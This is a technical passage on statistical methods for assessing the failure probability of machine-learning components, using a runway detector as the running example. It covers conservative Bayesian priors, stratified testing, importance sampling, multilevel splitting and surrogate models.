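The runway detector example uses *θ* = 0.9, *ε* = 10⁻⁴ and *p*₀ = 10⁻³. A detector with a miss probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach has a 74.1 per cent chance of completing 3,000 approaches without a miss, and one with a miss probability of 10⁻³ has a 5.0 per cent chance. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.667 and 0.005, so the confidence that the detector's miss probability is 10⁻⁴ is 0.667/0.672, or 99.3 per cent.

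| Belief that *p* ≤ 10⁻⁴ before testing | Confidence that *p* ≤ 10⁻³ after 3,000 successes | Successes needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | at least 62.3% | 5,710 |
| 50% | at least 93.7% | 3,270 |
| 90% | at least 99.3% | 830 |

Engineers with a strong prior belief need fewer than a third of the 2,995 approaches in the ordinary failure-free test. A 50 per cent belief does not reduce the number, because the method assumes the worst about the other 50 per cent. Engineers who start out 95 per cent sure that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ can claim 95 per cent confidence in 10⁻³ without any testing. The method accepts the engineers' stated beliefs without checking them, and is conservative only about what they leave unstated. It also never supports a limit stricter than *ε*, however many successes follow.

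Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the classical calculation, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that it does no worse. With the method, assessors need 69 million miles if they are already 90 per cent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and 476 million if they are only 10 per cent sure.

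The worst prior for one claim is not the worst for another, so assessors have to repeat the search when the claim changes. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, did this for claims about future demands. To be 99 per cent sure that software will handle its next 46 demands, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 demands without a failure. The paper then keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of *p* (up to 10⁻⁶, from there to 10⁻⁴, and above). Under the worst prior that agrees with those three probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861 demands without a failure, so most of the apparent strength of the evidence came from the assumed shape of the distribution within each range.

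### What one miss does to the confidence

Under the two-point prior, a single missed runway reduces the confidence to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it. The engineers said that *p* is probably at most 10⁻⁴ but did not rule out zero, so the worst prior can place all the favourable probability on a perfect detector. One miss proves that the detector isn't perfect, which leaves all the probability on inadequate detectors.

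To avoid this, the engineers must also set a lower limit on *p*, which states how good the detector could possibly be. For a network that interprets photographs, hardly anyone would object to a limit above zero, but its value matters a great deal. Suppose the engineers start with the 90 per cent belief, and the detector succeeds 3,000 times and then misses once. With a lower limit of 10⁻⁵, their confidence in 10⁻³ falls from 99.3 to 64 per cent, and about 2,400 further successes restore it to 95 per cent. With a limit of 10⁻⁶, it falls to 15 per cent, and restoring it to 95 per cent takes about 4,660 successes.

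Knowing more about the miss can lower the confidence further, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They consider classifiers that can fail in two ways, just as the runway detector can miss a runway or report one that is not there. Suppose an assessor has a lower limit for the two kinds of failure combined, but not for each. Later successes can restore the lost confidence if the assessor knows only that one failure occurred, but if the assessor also knows which kind it was, the confidence stays at zero permanently, because the worst prior may give a good classifier zero probability of failing in that way. An assessor who has only the total should therefore calculate the confidence for every possible split between the two kinds and use the lowest.

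After a failure, developers usually repair the fault and start counting again from zero. Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that a stricter test can result from keeping the whole record, including the failure, and assuming that the repair changed nothing. In the example with 46 future demands, a fresh start under the uniform prior requires another 4,602 successes. Keeping the record requires 9,229 demands in total, which would leave 4,627 even if the failure came on the last demand of the first test. Neither calculation is safe for a network that retraining may have made worse.

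Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper finds that when there are no failures but some doubt that successive results are independent, the worst-case confidence first rises with the number of successes and then falls towards zero. A very long run without failures begins to look like the result of a long spell of easy conditions. This matters mainly for service records, where good weather can last for weeks.

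### Where the belief comes from

With a 90 per cent prior belief in a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, the engineers need about 2,160 fewer test approaches, so an authority will want to know what supports that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved as good as intended in service, then lowering that fraction to allow for doubts about the data. For self-driving cars, they place most of their hope in simple safety subsystems that can stop the car. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods if it contains no machine learning. An aircraft might have a similar check on the runway detector, but the resulting belief would apply to the detector and the check together, not to the network alone.

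Another source is expert judgement. In formal elicitation, analysts ask specialists how surprised they would be by particular successes and failures, and turn the answers into probabilities. American nuclear regulators used such methods where they lacked data. These methods let others inspect the reasoning but do not guarantee that the probabilities are right, so Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation with every value that someone could reasonably defend.

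A team's track record can also be used to estimate the probability that its next product will meet its goal. If all *n* previous products met theirs, and the observer started with no opinion of the team, Littlewood and Strigini put this probability at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify a belief of 90 per cent. For the runway detector, each success would be an earlier network known to have a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴, and showing that for a single network takes about 30,000 approaches without a miss. Eight networks would need about 240,000 approaches, far more than the 2,160 that the belief would save, so this method is worthwhile only if the evidence already exists, for example from years of service. The formula also assumes that the new network is the same kind of product as the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure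 of similarity between software products.

### Evidence from an earlier network

The most relevant record is often the one from the network's immediate predecessor. Engineers who have retrained a detector may be fairly sure that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues let them state that belief as a probability *φ* and again look for the worst prior.

Suppose the engineers were 90 per cent sure that the old detector's failure probability was at most 10⁻⁴, and it then completed 3,000 approaches without a miss. They are also 90 per cent sure that the new detector is no worse. The worst prior contains three possibilities:

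| Old detector | New detector | Prior probability | Chance of the old detector's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practically perfect | Just above 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 100% |
| Just above 10⁻³ | Just above 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 5.0% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.8 | 74.1% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives 85 per cent confidence, before any tests of the new detector, that it meets its requirement. About 1,350 successful tests of the new detector would raise this to 95 per cent. If the engineers were 99 per cent sure that the new detector was no worse than the old one, the confidence would be 98 per cent without any new tests.

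More evidence about the old detector can reduce confidence in the new one. If the old detector had completed 30,000 approaches without a miss, confidence in the new one would drop to 28 per cent. A record that good suggests that the old detector was practically perfect, and the worst prior makes the new one inadequate in that case. Zhao and colleagues call this stage "too good to be true". Engineers who see it should re-examine their stated beliefs, since a failure-free record of that length would normally justify a stricter *ε* for the old detector.

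The same method applies when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has operated in winter and will now operate in summer. Because adverse situations make up 14 per cent of the winter profile and 9 per cent of the summer one, they are 90 per cent sure that summer is no worse. They also assume, for each season separately, an 80 per cent belief that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free situations in winter replace only about 120 such situations in summer.

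That is a modest saving, and the case is easy because weather records can show that a new airport has less snow. A retrained network is harder to assess, since there are no such records to confirm that it is no worse in daylight. The paper leaves changes to the software itself for future work.

### Choosing the conditions for the next tests

If the engineers keep a separate count for each condition, instead of the single count used so far, they can also use the posteriors to decide where to test next. Suppose that 70 per cent of approaches are by day, 20 per cent at dusk and 10 per cent at night, and that an early version of the detector has had 200 tests in each condition. With a uniform prior for each condition, the estimated miss rate is (*k* + 1)/202, where *k* is the number of misses in that condition.

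| Condition | Weight | Misses in 200 | Estimated miss rate | Standard deviation | Weight × deviation | Share of new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.070 | 0.049 | 56% |
| Dusk | 0.2 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.099 | 0.020 | 23% |
| Night | 0.1 | 6 | 3.5% | 0.183 | 0.018 | 21% |

The standard deviation measures how much a single result varies, and equals √[*r*(1 − *r*)] for a miss rate *r*. The overall failure probability is the weighted sum of the three rates. If *w* is a condition's weight, *σ* its standard deviation and *n* its number of tests, the variance of the estimate is the sum of *w*²*σ*²/*n* over the conditions. One more test in a condition lowers the variance by about *w*²*σ*²/*n*². The best division of tests makes this reduction equal in every condition, since otherwise moving a test from one condition to another would lower the variance further. The reductions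 are equal when *n* is proportional to *wσ*, a rule called *Neyman allocation*.

Under a rule that aims only to find failures, every new test would be at night, where the miss rate is highest. With 600 new tests, this should find about 21 misses, against about 7 under the other rule. The extra misses would be useful to developers who want examples for retraining, but testing only at night would make the estimate little more precise. The overall failure probability is currently estimated at 0.89 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.39 percentage points. The 600 night tests would reduce that deviation only to about 0.38 points, because more than three quarters of the variance comes from daylight, in which the detector has not yet missed a runway. Allocating the same number of tests as shown in the table would reduce it to about 0.26 points.

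If we used the raw miss rates instead of a uniform prior, daylight would have a miss rate and standard deviation of zero and would get no new tests, even though 200 successes cannot rule out a miss rate of one in a hundred.

The shares apply to all the tests that will count towards the estimate. If the engineers retrain the detector before the next batch, the old results no longer count and only help them to plan. If they keep the same version, its first 600 tests still count, and they should run 79 per cent of the new tests in daylight to reach the right proportions over all 1,200. In either case, they must draw approaches at random within each condition and weight the results by the profile.

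When Dong, Huang and colleagues wrote *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), they knew of only two studies that had tested neural networks in a way that took the operational profile into account. Li and colleagues divided the inputs into groups using information from the network and sampled from each group. Guerriero and colleagues used signs that the network might misclassify an input to find more failures, while keeping the accuracy estimate unbiased. Stratified tests like these treat each group as a unit, whereas *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* uses a surrogate model to predict failures at untested points from the results at tested ones.

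### From three conditions to thousands of cells

Three conditions are a coarse division, since "night" includes both a full moon and heavy cloud. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the whole input space into small *cells*. Each cell has its own failure rate and a probability under the operational profile, and the overall failure probability is again the sum of the failure rates weighted by these probabilities.

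Each cell must be small enough that all inputs in it have the same correct answer. Earlier work on image datasets found that images with different labels are always at least some minimum distance apart. If a cell is smaller than this distance, one labelled example gives the correct answer for the whole cell. Testers can then generate any number of variations of that example within the cell without labelling them.

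The worked example comes from a challenge set by the railway company Siemens Mobility. A network has to sort points in a square into two classes. The closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so the researchers divide the square into 62,500 cells (250 × 250) with sides of 0.004. They estimate each cell's share of the profile by smoothing the distribution of the existing data, and they estimate its failure rate by running the network on random points inside the cell.

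Both numbers are uncertain. If a cell's weight *w* and failure rate *λ* are independent, with averages E and variances V, the variance of their product is

E(*λ*)²V(*w*) + E(*w*)²V(*λ*) + V(*w*)V(*λ*).

The researchers add up these variances over all the cells and take the average plus 1.645 standard deviations as a 95 per cent upper bound. This bound includes uncertainty about the profile. The three-condition example leaves that uncertainty out because it treats the weights as exactly known, and the same calculation there gives a bound of about 1.5 per cent.

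Two of the method's shortcuts could make a poor network look good. In the many cells that contain no labelled example, the researchers count the network's most frequent answer as correct, so a network that is wrong throughout such a cell would get a perfect score there. Also, a cell in which the random points produce no failures gets a failure rate of zero with a variance of zero, as if the network could not fail there. The same mistake would have left the runway detector without new daylight tests. In cells that contain examples of both classes, the researchers cautiously assume that the network always fails.

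The larger obstacle is the number of cells. For greyscale images of only 28 by 28 pixels, dividing each pixel's brightness into 250 steps would give 250⁷⁸⁴ cells, a number with 1,880 digits. Dong and colleagues extended the method, aiming to make it more scalable, and tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle. For a camera on an aircraft, engineers would need a much simpler description of the scene than its pixels, and would then have to show that the detector behaves the same way on all images that share a description.

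### Confidence that changes during operation

Updating can continue after the system enters service. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and colleagues (2026) attach monitors to individual claims in a safety argument and revise the confidence in each claim as results arrive. They use *subjective logic*, which divides confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). Adding half the uncertainty to belief gives (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2), which is the mean of the beta distribution obtained by updating a uniform prior with the same observations.

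One example is a network that finds traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before operation, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. During operation, a monitor examines successive windows of ten images and counts an image as a violation if the network misses at least half the cones within a set distance. If five of the ten images are violations, the network may be failing at that moment, but ordinary beta updating would lower its mean estimated detection rate only from 95.6 to 95.4 per cent, because ten new results have little effect when added to 2,440 old ones.

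Herd and colleagues therefore deliberately depart from Bayes' theorem. Their rule first adds the new observations in the usual way, then moves some belief directly to disbelief in response to the violations. In their simulations, belief drops as soon as violations appear and recovers slowly afterwards, so the rule is a good basis for an alarm that prompts an operator to step in or a developer to collect new data.

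The rule is less suitable for showing that a detector meets a limit of 10⁻³, because after a penalty the number no longer estimates how often the network fails. The combined total also has no clear unit, since the test results are counted in cones and the monitor's results in images. The rule assumes that successive windows are independent, although ten images of a hidden cone are likely to be followed by ten more. The trial took place in a simulator, which supplied the monitor with the true number of cones. An aircraft in service would need another source for the true position of the runway, such as satellite navigation, to count its detector's misses.

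## Estimating rare failures by sampling dangerous conditions more often

Random testing can measure a failure probability near 10⁻³, but many failures in aviation have to be much rarer. Suppose that a system fails once in a million demands, so that *p* = 10⁻⁶, and that engineers want to measure *p* instead of just putting a limit on it. The share of failures in *N* random tests has a standard deviation of √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*]. Dividing this by *p* gives the relative error:

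√[(1 − *p*)/(*pN*)].

For small *p*, this is one over the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10 per cent therefore requires 100 failures, which take about 10⁸ tests. To be 95 per cent sure of coming within 10 per cent, the engineers need about four times as many tests, or 3.8 × 10⁸ by Wiesbrock's formula. At 75 seconds per simulated approach, even 10⁸ tests would take one computer about 240 years, and nearly all the approaches would succeed.

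### Weighting the results

*Importance sampling* draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur in service and gives each result a weight to correct for it. Let *x* stand for the conditions of one test, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails under them and 0 if it doesn't. Let *g*(*x*) be the probability density of *x* in the operational profile, and *h*(*x*) its density in the distribution that the testers use instead. The failure probability is then

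*p* = ∫ *f*(*x*) *g*(*x*) d*x* = ∫ *f*(*x*) [*g*(*x*)/*h*(*x*)] *h*(*x*) d*x*.

The second integral is an average over draws from *h*, with each failure multiplied by the weight *w*(*x*) = *g*(*x*)/*h*(*x*). The testers therefore draw *N* cases from *h* and calculate

*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*xᵢ*) *w*(*xᵢ*).

If *h* can produce every condition in which the system fails, this estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it equals *p* on average over many repetitions of the whole test.

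In a simple example, a single disturbance, such as a gust of wind, follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The system fails if the disturbance exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. Moving the centre of the curve to 4.75 makes about half of all draws failures, and each draw *x* then has a weight of exp(11.28 − 4.75*x*). A failure at 4.75 counts as 1.26 × 10⁻⁵ of a failure. One at 6 counts as only 3.3 × 10⁻⁸, because moving the curve makes such a strong disturbance more likely by a much larger factor.

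The relative error now depends on how much the weights vary. It is √[(*R* − 1)/*N*], where *R* is the average of *f*(*x*)*w*(*x*)² divided by *p*². In this example *R* is 6.38, so about 540 tests give a relative error of 10 per cent. Plain sampling would need about 180,000 times as many tests for the same error.

### Choosing where to sample

The ideal distribution contains only failures, in the same proportions as in service. Every weight would then equal *p*, and a single test would give the exact answer. Using this distribution requires already knowing where the system fails and how often, but methods can try to approximate it, as *Bayesian Safety Validation* does with its surrogate model.

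The *cross-entropy method* approaches the ideal sampling distribution in rounds. In each round, the testers draw a batch of cases, keep the 10% that came closest to failure, and fit a new sampling distribution to those, using the weights to correct for how they were drawn. In the gust example with large batches, the centre of the bell curve moves from 0 to 1.76, then to 3.32 and then to 4.80, where about half of the draws are failures. The method needs a graded result, such as how close the aircraft came to its limit. If the only results are pass and fail, testers can't tell from a first batch without failures which way to move the distribution. *Bayesian Safety Validation* does not use the method for this reason.

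Finding failures quickly does not show how often they occur. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained a controller to brake a simulated car on a road with a patch of different friction, then searched for situations in which it crashed. They compared random search with sampling from a distribution fitted to crashes from the controller's training. Averaged over ten crashes, random search took 30,298 simulated runs to find each crash, and the fitted distribution took 6. The random search result shows that the controller crashes about three times in 100,000 runs, while the fitted distribution's result measures only how quickly that method finds crashes.

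### When the new distribution misses a failure

Suppose the system in the gust example also fails when the disturbance is below −4.75. The true failure probability is then twice as high, at 2.03 × 10⁻⁶. A draw from the moved bell curve lands in this second region about once in 10²¹ times, so the 540 tests will still give an estimate of 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, with an apparent error of 10 per cent. The estimate is still unbiased, but only because a draw from the second region, though almost impossible, would have a weight of more than 5 × 10¹⁴. In practice, the estimate is half the true value, and an engineer could not detect the error from the test results.

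The runway detector could wrongly pass its test this way. Engineers who know that it does badly in snow might run all 2,000 test approaches in snow, where it misses about 100 runways. Snow makes up 1 per cent of service, so each miss has a weight of 0.01. The estimated failure probability is then 5 × 10⁻⁴, half the permitted value, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 × 10⁻⁴. The true probability is 1.19 × 10⁻³, mostly because of haze, which the engineers did not include in the test.

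One way to detect the omission is to average the weights over all tests, including those the system passed. The average should be about 1. For the snow tests it is 0.01, which shows that 99 per cent of the profile is missing. A low average doesn't always mean the estimate is bad. The 540 gust tests would usually average far below 1 too, because they hardly ever include ordinary weather, but their estimate is still good if the system has only one failure region.

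Testers should also check how the weight is spread over the failures. In the gust example, the roughly 270 failures provide about as much information as 85 equally weighted ones would. If one failure had half of the total weight, the estimate would depend largely on a single test.

A stronger defence is to keep drawing some tests from the original profile. If a share *s* of the tests comes from the dangerous distribution and the rest from the profile, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − *s*). With half of the 2,000 approaches drawn from the profile, a miss in haze has a weight of nearly 2 and adds about 10⁻³ to the estimate, which the engineers could hardly overlook. But the 1,000 approaches from the profile have only an even chance of including a miss outside snow, so although the mixture limits the damage from an omission, the engineers may still not notice it.

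A third precaution is to separate the search for dangerous conditions from the final estimate. The testers run as many exploratory tests as they like, then fix the sampling distribution and estimate the failure probability from new draws. They usually can't weight the exploratory tests properly, because each one depended on earlier results in a complicated way. Adjusting the distribution until the estimate fell below the limit would also amount to repeating the test until the detector passed.

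### Find, target and certify

The assurance company DNV worked with the University of California, Berkeley, to develop a procedure that uses all of these ideas except the check on the weights. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* calls the procedure's three stages find, target and certify. First, the testers use a surrogate model to explore the conditions and learn roughly where the system fails. They then draw test conditions from a mixture of that region and the original profile. Finally, they calculate an upper bound on the failure probability.

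The usual binomial bound does not apply, because failures no longer count equally. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one that does. With a probability of at least 1 − *α*,

*p* ≤ *p̂* + √[2*V* ln(2/*α*)/*N*] + 7 ln(2/*α*) / [3(*N* − 1)(1 − *s*)].

*V* is the variance of the weighted results. The second term is small when the testers have chosen well which conditions to sample more often, and the third is added to allow for failures they have missed.

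Dietrich and colleagues tried the procedure on two simulated systems. In the first, one car follows another and must brake in time. They calculated a set of supposedly safe speeds and distances for a car that decelerates at 8 metres per second squared, then tested a car that decelerates at only 3. It crashed in 0.845 per cent of cases, all near the edge of the set. The gap between the new bound and this figure shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, compared with 1/√*N* for the binomial bound. The 1/*N* rate can't last, because the tests drawn from the original profile keep *V* above zero and the second term shrinks only as 1/√*N*.

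The second system was a small drone with four rotors, whose state was described by twelve numbers. It had to climb above 0.92 metres within a second and stay below 1.5 metres. The surrogate model missed some of the drone's failures, so the researchers drew only 15 per cent of the tests from the dangerous region. After a million tests, the new method gave an upper bound of 0.0138 on the failure probability, and the binomial method gave 0.0143. The true probability was about 0.0137.

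This is an improvement, but the drone fails once in 73 flights, which is not rare, and plain sampling had already done nearly as well. The advantage also disappears if the aim is only to show that the runway detector meets its limit. With half of the tests drawn from the profile and *α* = 0.05, the third term alone stays above 10⁻³ until there are about 17,200 tests, while the failure-free rule needs 2,995.

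A better formula could reduce that number, but not below a certain point. A detector's only failures might lie outside the region that the search found, with a total probability just over 10⁻³. Only tests drawn from the profile could expose them, and the engineers would need about 2,995 such tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure, or 5,990 in all if half are drawn elsewhere. Importance sampling therefore saves tests in measuring the failures that the search has found, but it cannot reduce the number needed to rule out others. To rule those out with fewer tests, the engineers need a separate argument that the search has found every important failure region. In the gust example, they might be able to argue this from the physics, if a stronger gust is always worse.

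DNV also says the result holds only if the simulator is realistic enough and the profile is appropriate, and it wants these assumptions stated openly so that others can challenge them.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Importance sampling works badly for images, because an image consists of thousands or millions of numbers, whereas a gust is only one. Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve and the testers' version is 10 per cent too wide. For one pixel, this raises the number of tests needed by about 1.5 per cent. For the 784 pixels of a small image of a handwritten digit, the increases multiply to a factor of about 160,000, even if the noise in those pixels has no effect on whether the network fails. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) reject the cross-entropy method, which relies on importance sampling, for this reason in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural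 Network Robustness*.

They use *multilevel splitting*, which divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It needs a score that rises as the network gets closer to an error and reaches zero when the error occurs. For a network that classifies images, this can be the highest output for any wrong class minus the output for the right one. If *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on are rising levels of the score *S*, ending at zero, then

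P(*S* ≥ 0) = P(*S* ≥ *L*₁) × P(*S* ≥ *L*₂ | *S* ≥ *L*₁) × …

Each factor after the first is the chance that an input that has reached one level also reaches the next. The method draws 10,000 inputs from the profile and sets the first level at the score that a tenth of them reach. It discards the inputs below that level and copies the rest until there are 10,000 again. Since many are now identical, it moves each one through 1,000 small random steps, cancelling any step that would take it back below the level. It then sets the next level in the same way and continues until the level reaches zero. In the gust example, the levels would correspond to disturbances of about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75, and six factors of about a tenth multiply to 10⁻⁶.

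With those settings, each round of moves takes ten million runs of the network. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes five rounds, or 5 × 10⁷ runs, half as many as plain sampling needs for similar precision. Estimating a probability of 10⁻¹² takes 1.1 × 10⁸ runs, compared with 10¹⁴ for plain sampling.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already determined whether each of 500 properties held for this network, and 172 did not. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws took about three minutes and missed the eight rarest. The method's estimates also agreed with those from plain sampling on an image classifier with about two million parameters, in cases common enough for plain sampling to measure. Splitting would never finish if no violation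 existed, so it stops and returns zero when the estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, greatly reduced the computation the method needs and turned it into a test with a stated error rate. Their version keeps only a few inputs, called *particles*. At each step it removes the particle with the lowest score and replaces it with a moved copy of another. With *N* particles, the number of steps completed before the first failure follows a Poisson distribution with an average of *N* ln(1/*p*). For two particles and *p* = 10⁻¹⁰, the average is about 46 steps. If 64 steps pass without a failure, the tester can claim with 99 per cent confidence that *p* is below 10⁻¹⁰. At 40 moves per step, this takes about 2,560 runs of the network, whereas the failure-free rule needs 4.6 × 10¹⁰ tests for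 the same claim.

The guarantee assumes that each replacement is a fresh random draw from all inputs above the current level. But each replacement is a copy of another particle, moved a few dozen steps, and with two particles there is only one to copy. If the network fails in a distant part of the input space, the particles may never reach it.

Tit and colleagues compared their method with a formal verifier on 225 checks of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks. The method accepted all 107 properties that the verifier proved. It also accepted 9 of the 112 that the verifier rejected, even with the limit on failure probability set at 10⁻⁵⁰. They conclude that the limit was still too high, which is hard to believe for a network with five inputs. If each input had a billion equally likely values, any single combination of them would have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁵, which is already above the limit.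 It seems more likely that the method's samples missed the region where the network fails. All ten repetitions gave the same decisions, so repeating the test would not have revealed the mistake.

Their later paper, *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023), supports this suspicion. The 2018 version tends to underestimate the failure probability, especially when it makes few moves per level. For one image network with about 11 million parameters, it estimated the probability as zero even with many particles and moves, while the newer methods found failures. The new method moves the particles mainly along the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest, instead of at random. Training algorithms also use gradients. On a network that reads handwritten digits, ten such moves per level gave about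 the same answer as 500 random ones, with much less variation between runs. Each gradient takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, and the tester needs access to the network's internals.

For the runway detector, the score could be based on its confidence that a runway is in view. Splitting would then work well for haze, which lowers the confidence gradually. Splitting would be less reliable for an unusual pattern of runway lights that makes the detector fail suddenly, because the scores of similar scenes would not show that a failure was close.

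### Finding a network's errors while measuring its accuracy

Labelling is the main expense of testing a network on real photographs. Testers may have a large pool of unlabelled images collected in service but only enough money to label 200. A random sample of 200 gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate but contains few errors for developers to learn from.

DeepEST, a method that Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, introduced, tries to serve both purposes. It picks the first image at random. After that, it makes a random choice with a probability of 20 per cent, and otherwise favours images that look suspicious, for example because the network's own confidence in its answer is low. If the image picked at step *k* had a probability *q* of being chosen, the estimated error rate at that step is

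*z* = (1/*N*) (errors found so far + *y*/*q*),

where *N* is the number of images in the pool and *y* is 1 if the network got the new image wrong. Errors already found count once each, and a new error stands for 1/*q* images. The final estimate is the average over all steps.

The researchers tested the method on five pairings of network and image set, each with a pool of 10,000 images. They labelled 200 at a time and repeated every test 30 times. In one variant, images were rated as suspicious based on confidence alone. In another, the rating combined confidence with how much the image differed from the training images. In the table, a squared error above 1 means the estimate was less accurate than one from random sampling.

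| Network and images | Errors in the pool | Found at random | Found, confidence | Found, combined | Squared error, confidence | Squared error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, digits | 95 | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| LeNet5, digits | 132 | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| ConvNet12, 10 kinds of object | 1,934 | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| VGG16, 10 kinds of object | 641 | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
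| VGG16, 100 kinds of object | 2,952 | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The confidence variant found the most errors but gave a worse estimate than random sampling every time. The combined variant found fewer errors, but its estimates were better than those from random sampling in three of five cases.

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) made a larger comparison, testing eight sampling schemes on eleven networks. DeepEST again found many errors but was one of the two worst schemes at estimating accuracy. Stratified sampling gave the most dependable estimates. It divided the images into ten groups, for example by confidence, and used Neyman allocation to decide how many to sample from each. This scheme was among the best three in 22 of 24 comparisons, plain random sampling in 12, and DeepEST in none.

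Guerriero and colleagues trace the worst estimates to errors that the network makes with high confidence. Suppose testers draw 200 images from 10,000, with probabilities proportional to one minus the network's confidence, and that this quantity averages 0.02. An error made at 50 per cent confidence adds 0.0002 to the estimated error rate. One made at 99.99 per cent confidence adds 1, so that one image raises the estimate to 100 per cent. Such a draw is very unlikely, and without it the estimate is slightly too low. DeepEST's random picks prevent this extreme by limiting the weight of any error to about 5. Mixing in the original profile limits weights in importance sampling in the same way.

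The weights also have to allow for the pool shrinking as testers remove images from it. *ProEval* (2026), a study of how to evaluate generative AI, includes a correction for this among the methods it compares. If *M* images are to be labelled and the *m*th had a probability *q* of being chosen from those left, its weight is

1 + [(*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)] × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1].

The weight is 1 if every remaining image was equally likely to be chosen. It also becomes 1 when the testers label the whole pool, because nothing is left to estimate. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies DeepEST and several of the other schemes to language models that work with computer code.

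The most accurate network in the two studies by Guerriero and colleagues was wrong on about one image in a hundred, ten times the runway detector's limit of 10⁻³. For any of these schemes, 200 labels are far too few to estimate a failure probability that small. A single error with DeepEST's maximum weight of 5 would add 0.025 to the estimate, 25 times the limit.

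## Letting a statistical model choose each next test

Stratified and importance sampling work best when engineers already know which conditions are dangerous, and multilevel splitting needs a score that rises as a failure approaches. Engineers may lack both that knowledge and such a score, and may be able to run only about a thousand pass-or-fail tests on a simulator that takes a minute or more per test. They can then fit a *surrogate model*, a fast statistical model that predicts from past tests which conditions make the real system fail. An *acquisition rule* uses these predictions to pick the next test.

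*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* uses this approach to estimate a failure probability. Robert Moss and Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University developed the method with Maxime Gariel and Arthur Dubois of Xwing, and tried it on Xwing's runway detector. The method needs no access to the network's internals.

### A surrogate fitted to passes and failures

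The surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, which treats an unknown function as a random one whose values at neighbouring points tend to be similar. A covariance function states how similar they are. Moss and colleagues use

*c*(*x*, *x*′) = *v*² exp(−|*x* − *x*′|/*ℓ*),

where *x* and *x*′ are two sets of test conditions and |*x* − *x*′| is the distance between them. Both *v* and *ℓ* are about 0.905. A test result therefore strongly affects predictions for nearby conditions and hardly affects those several units away.

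A Gaussian process can take any value, but a failure probability must lie between 0 and 1. The method therefore works with the *logit*, ln[*y*/(1 − *y*)], which maps that range onto the whole number line. The logits of 0 and 1 are infinite, so the method records a pass as a small number *ε* and a failure as 1 − *ε*. With *ε* = 0.01, a pass has a logit of −4.6 and a failure has a logit of +4.6. Before any tests, the predicted logit is zero everywhere, which corresponds to a failure probability of one half.

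Let **z** be the list of logits from the tests so far, **C** the matrix of covariances between the tested conditions, and **c**(*x*) the list of covariances between those conditions and an untested condition *x*. The predicted logit at *x* and its variance are

*m*(*x*) = **c**(*x*)ᵀ **C**⁻¹ **z**

*σ*²(*x*) = *c*(*x*, *x*) − **c**(*x*)ᵀ **C**⁻¹ **c**(*x*).

The prediction is a weighted sum of past results. Converting it back from a logit gives the predicted failure probability, *f̂*(*x*).

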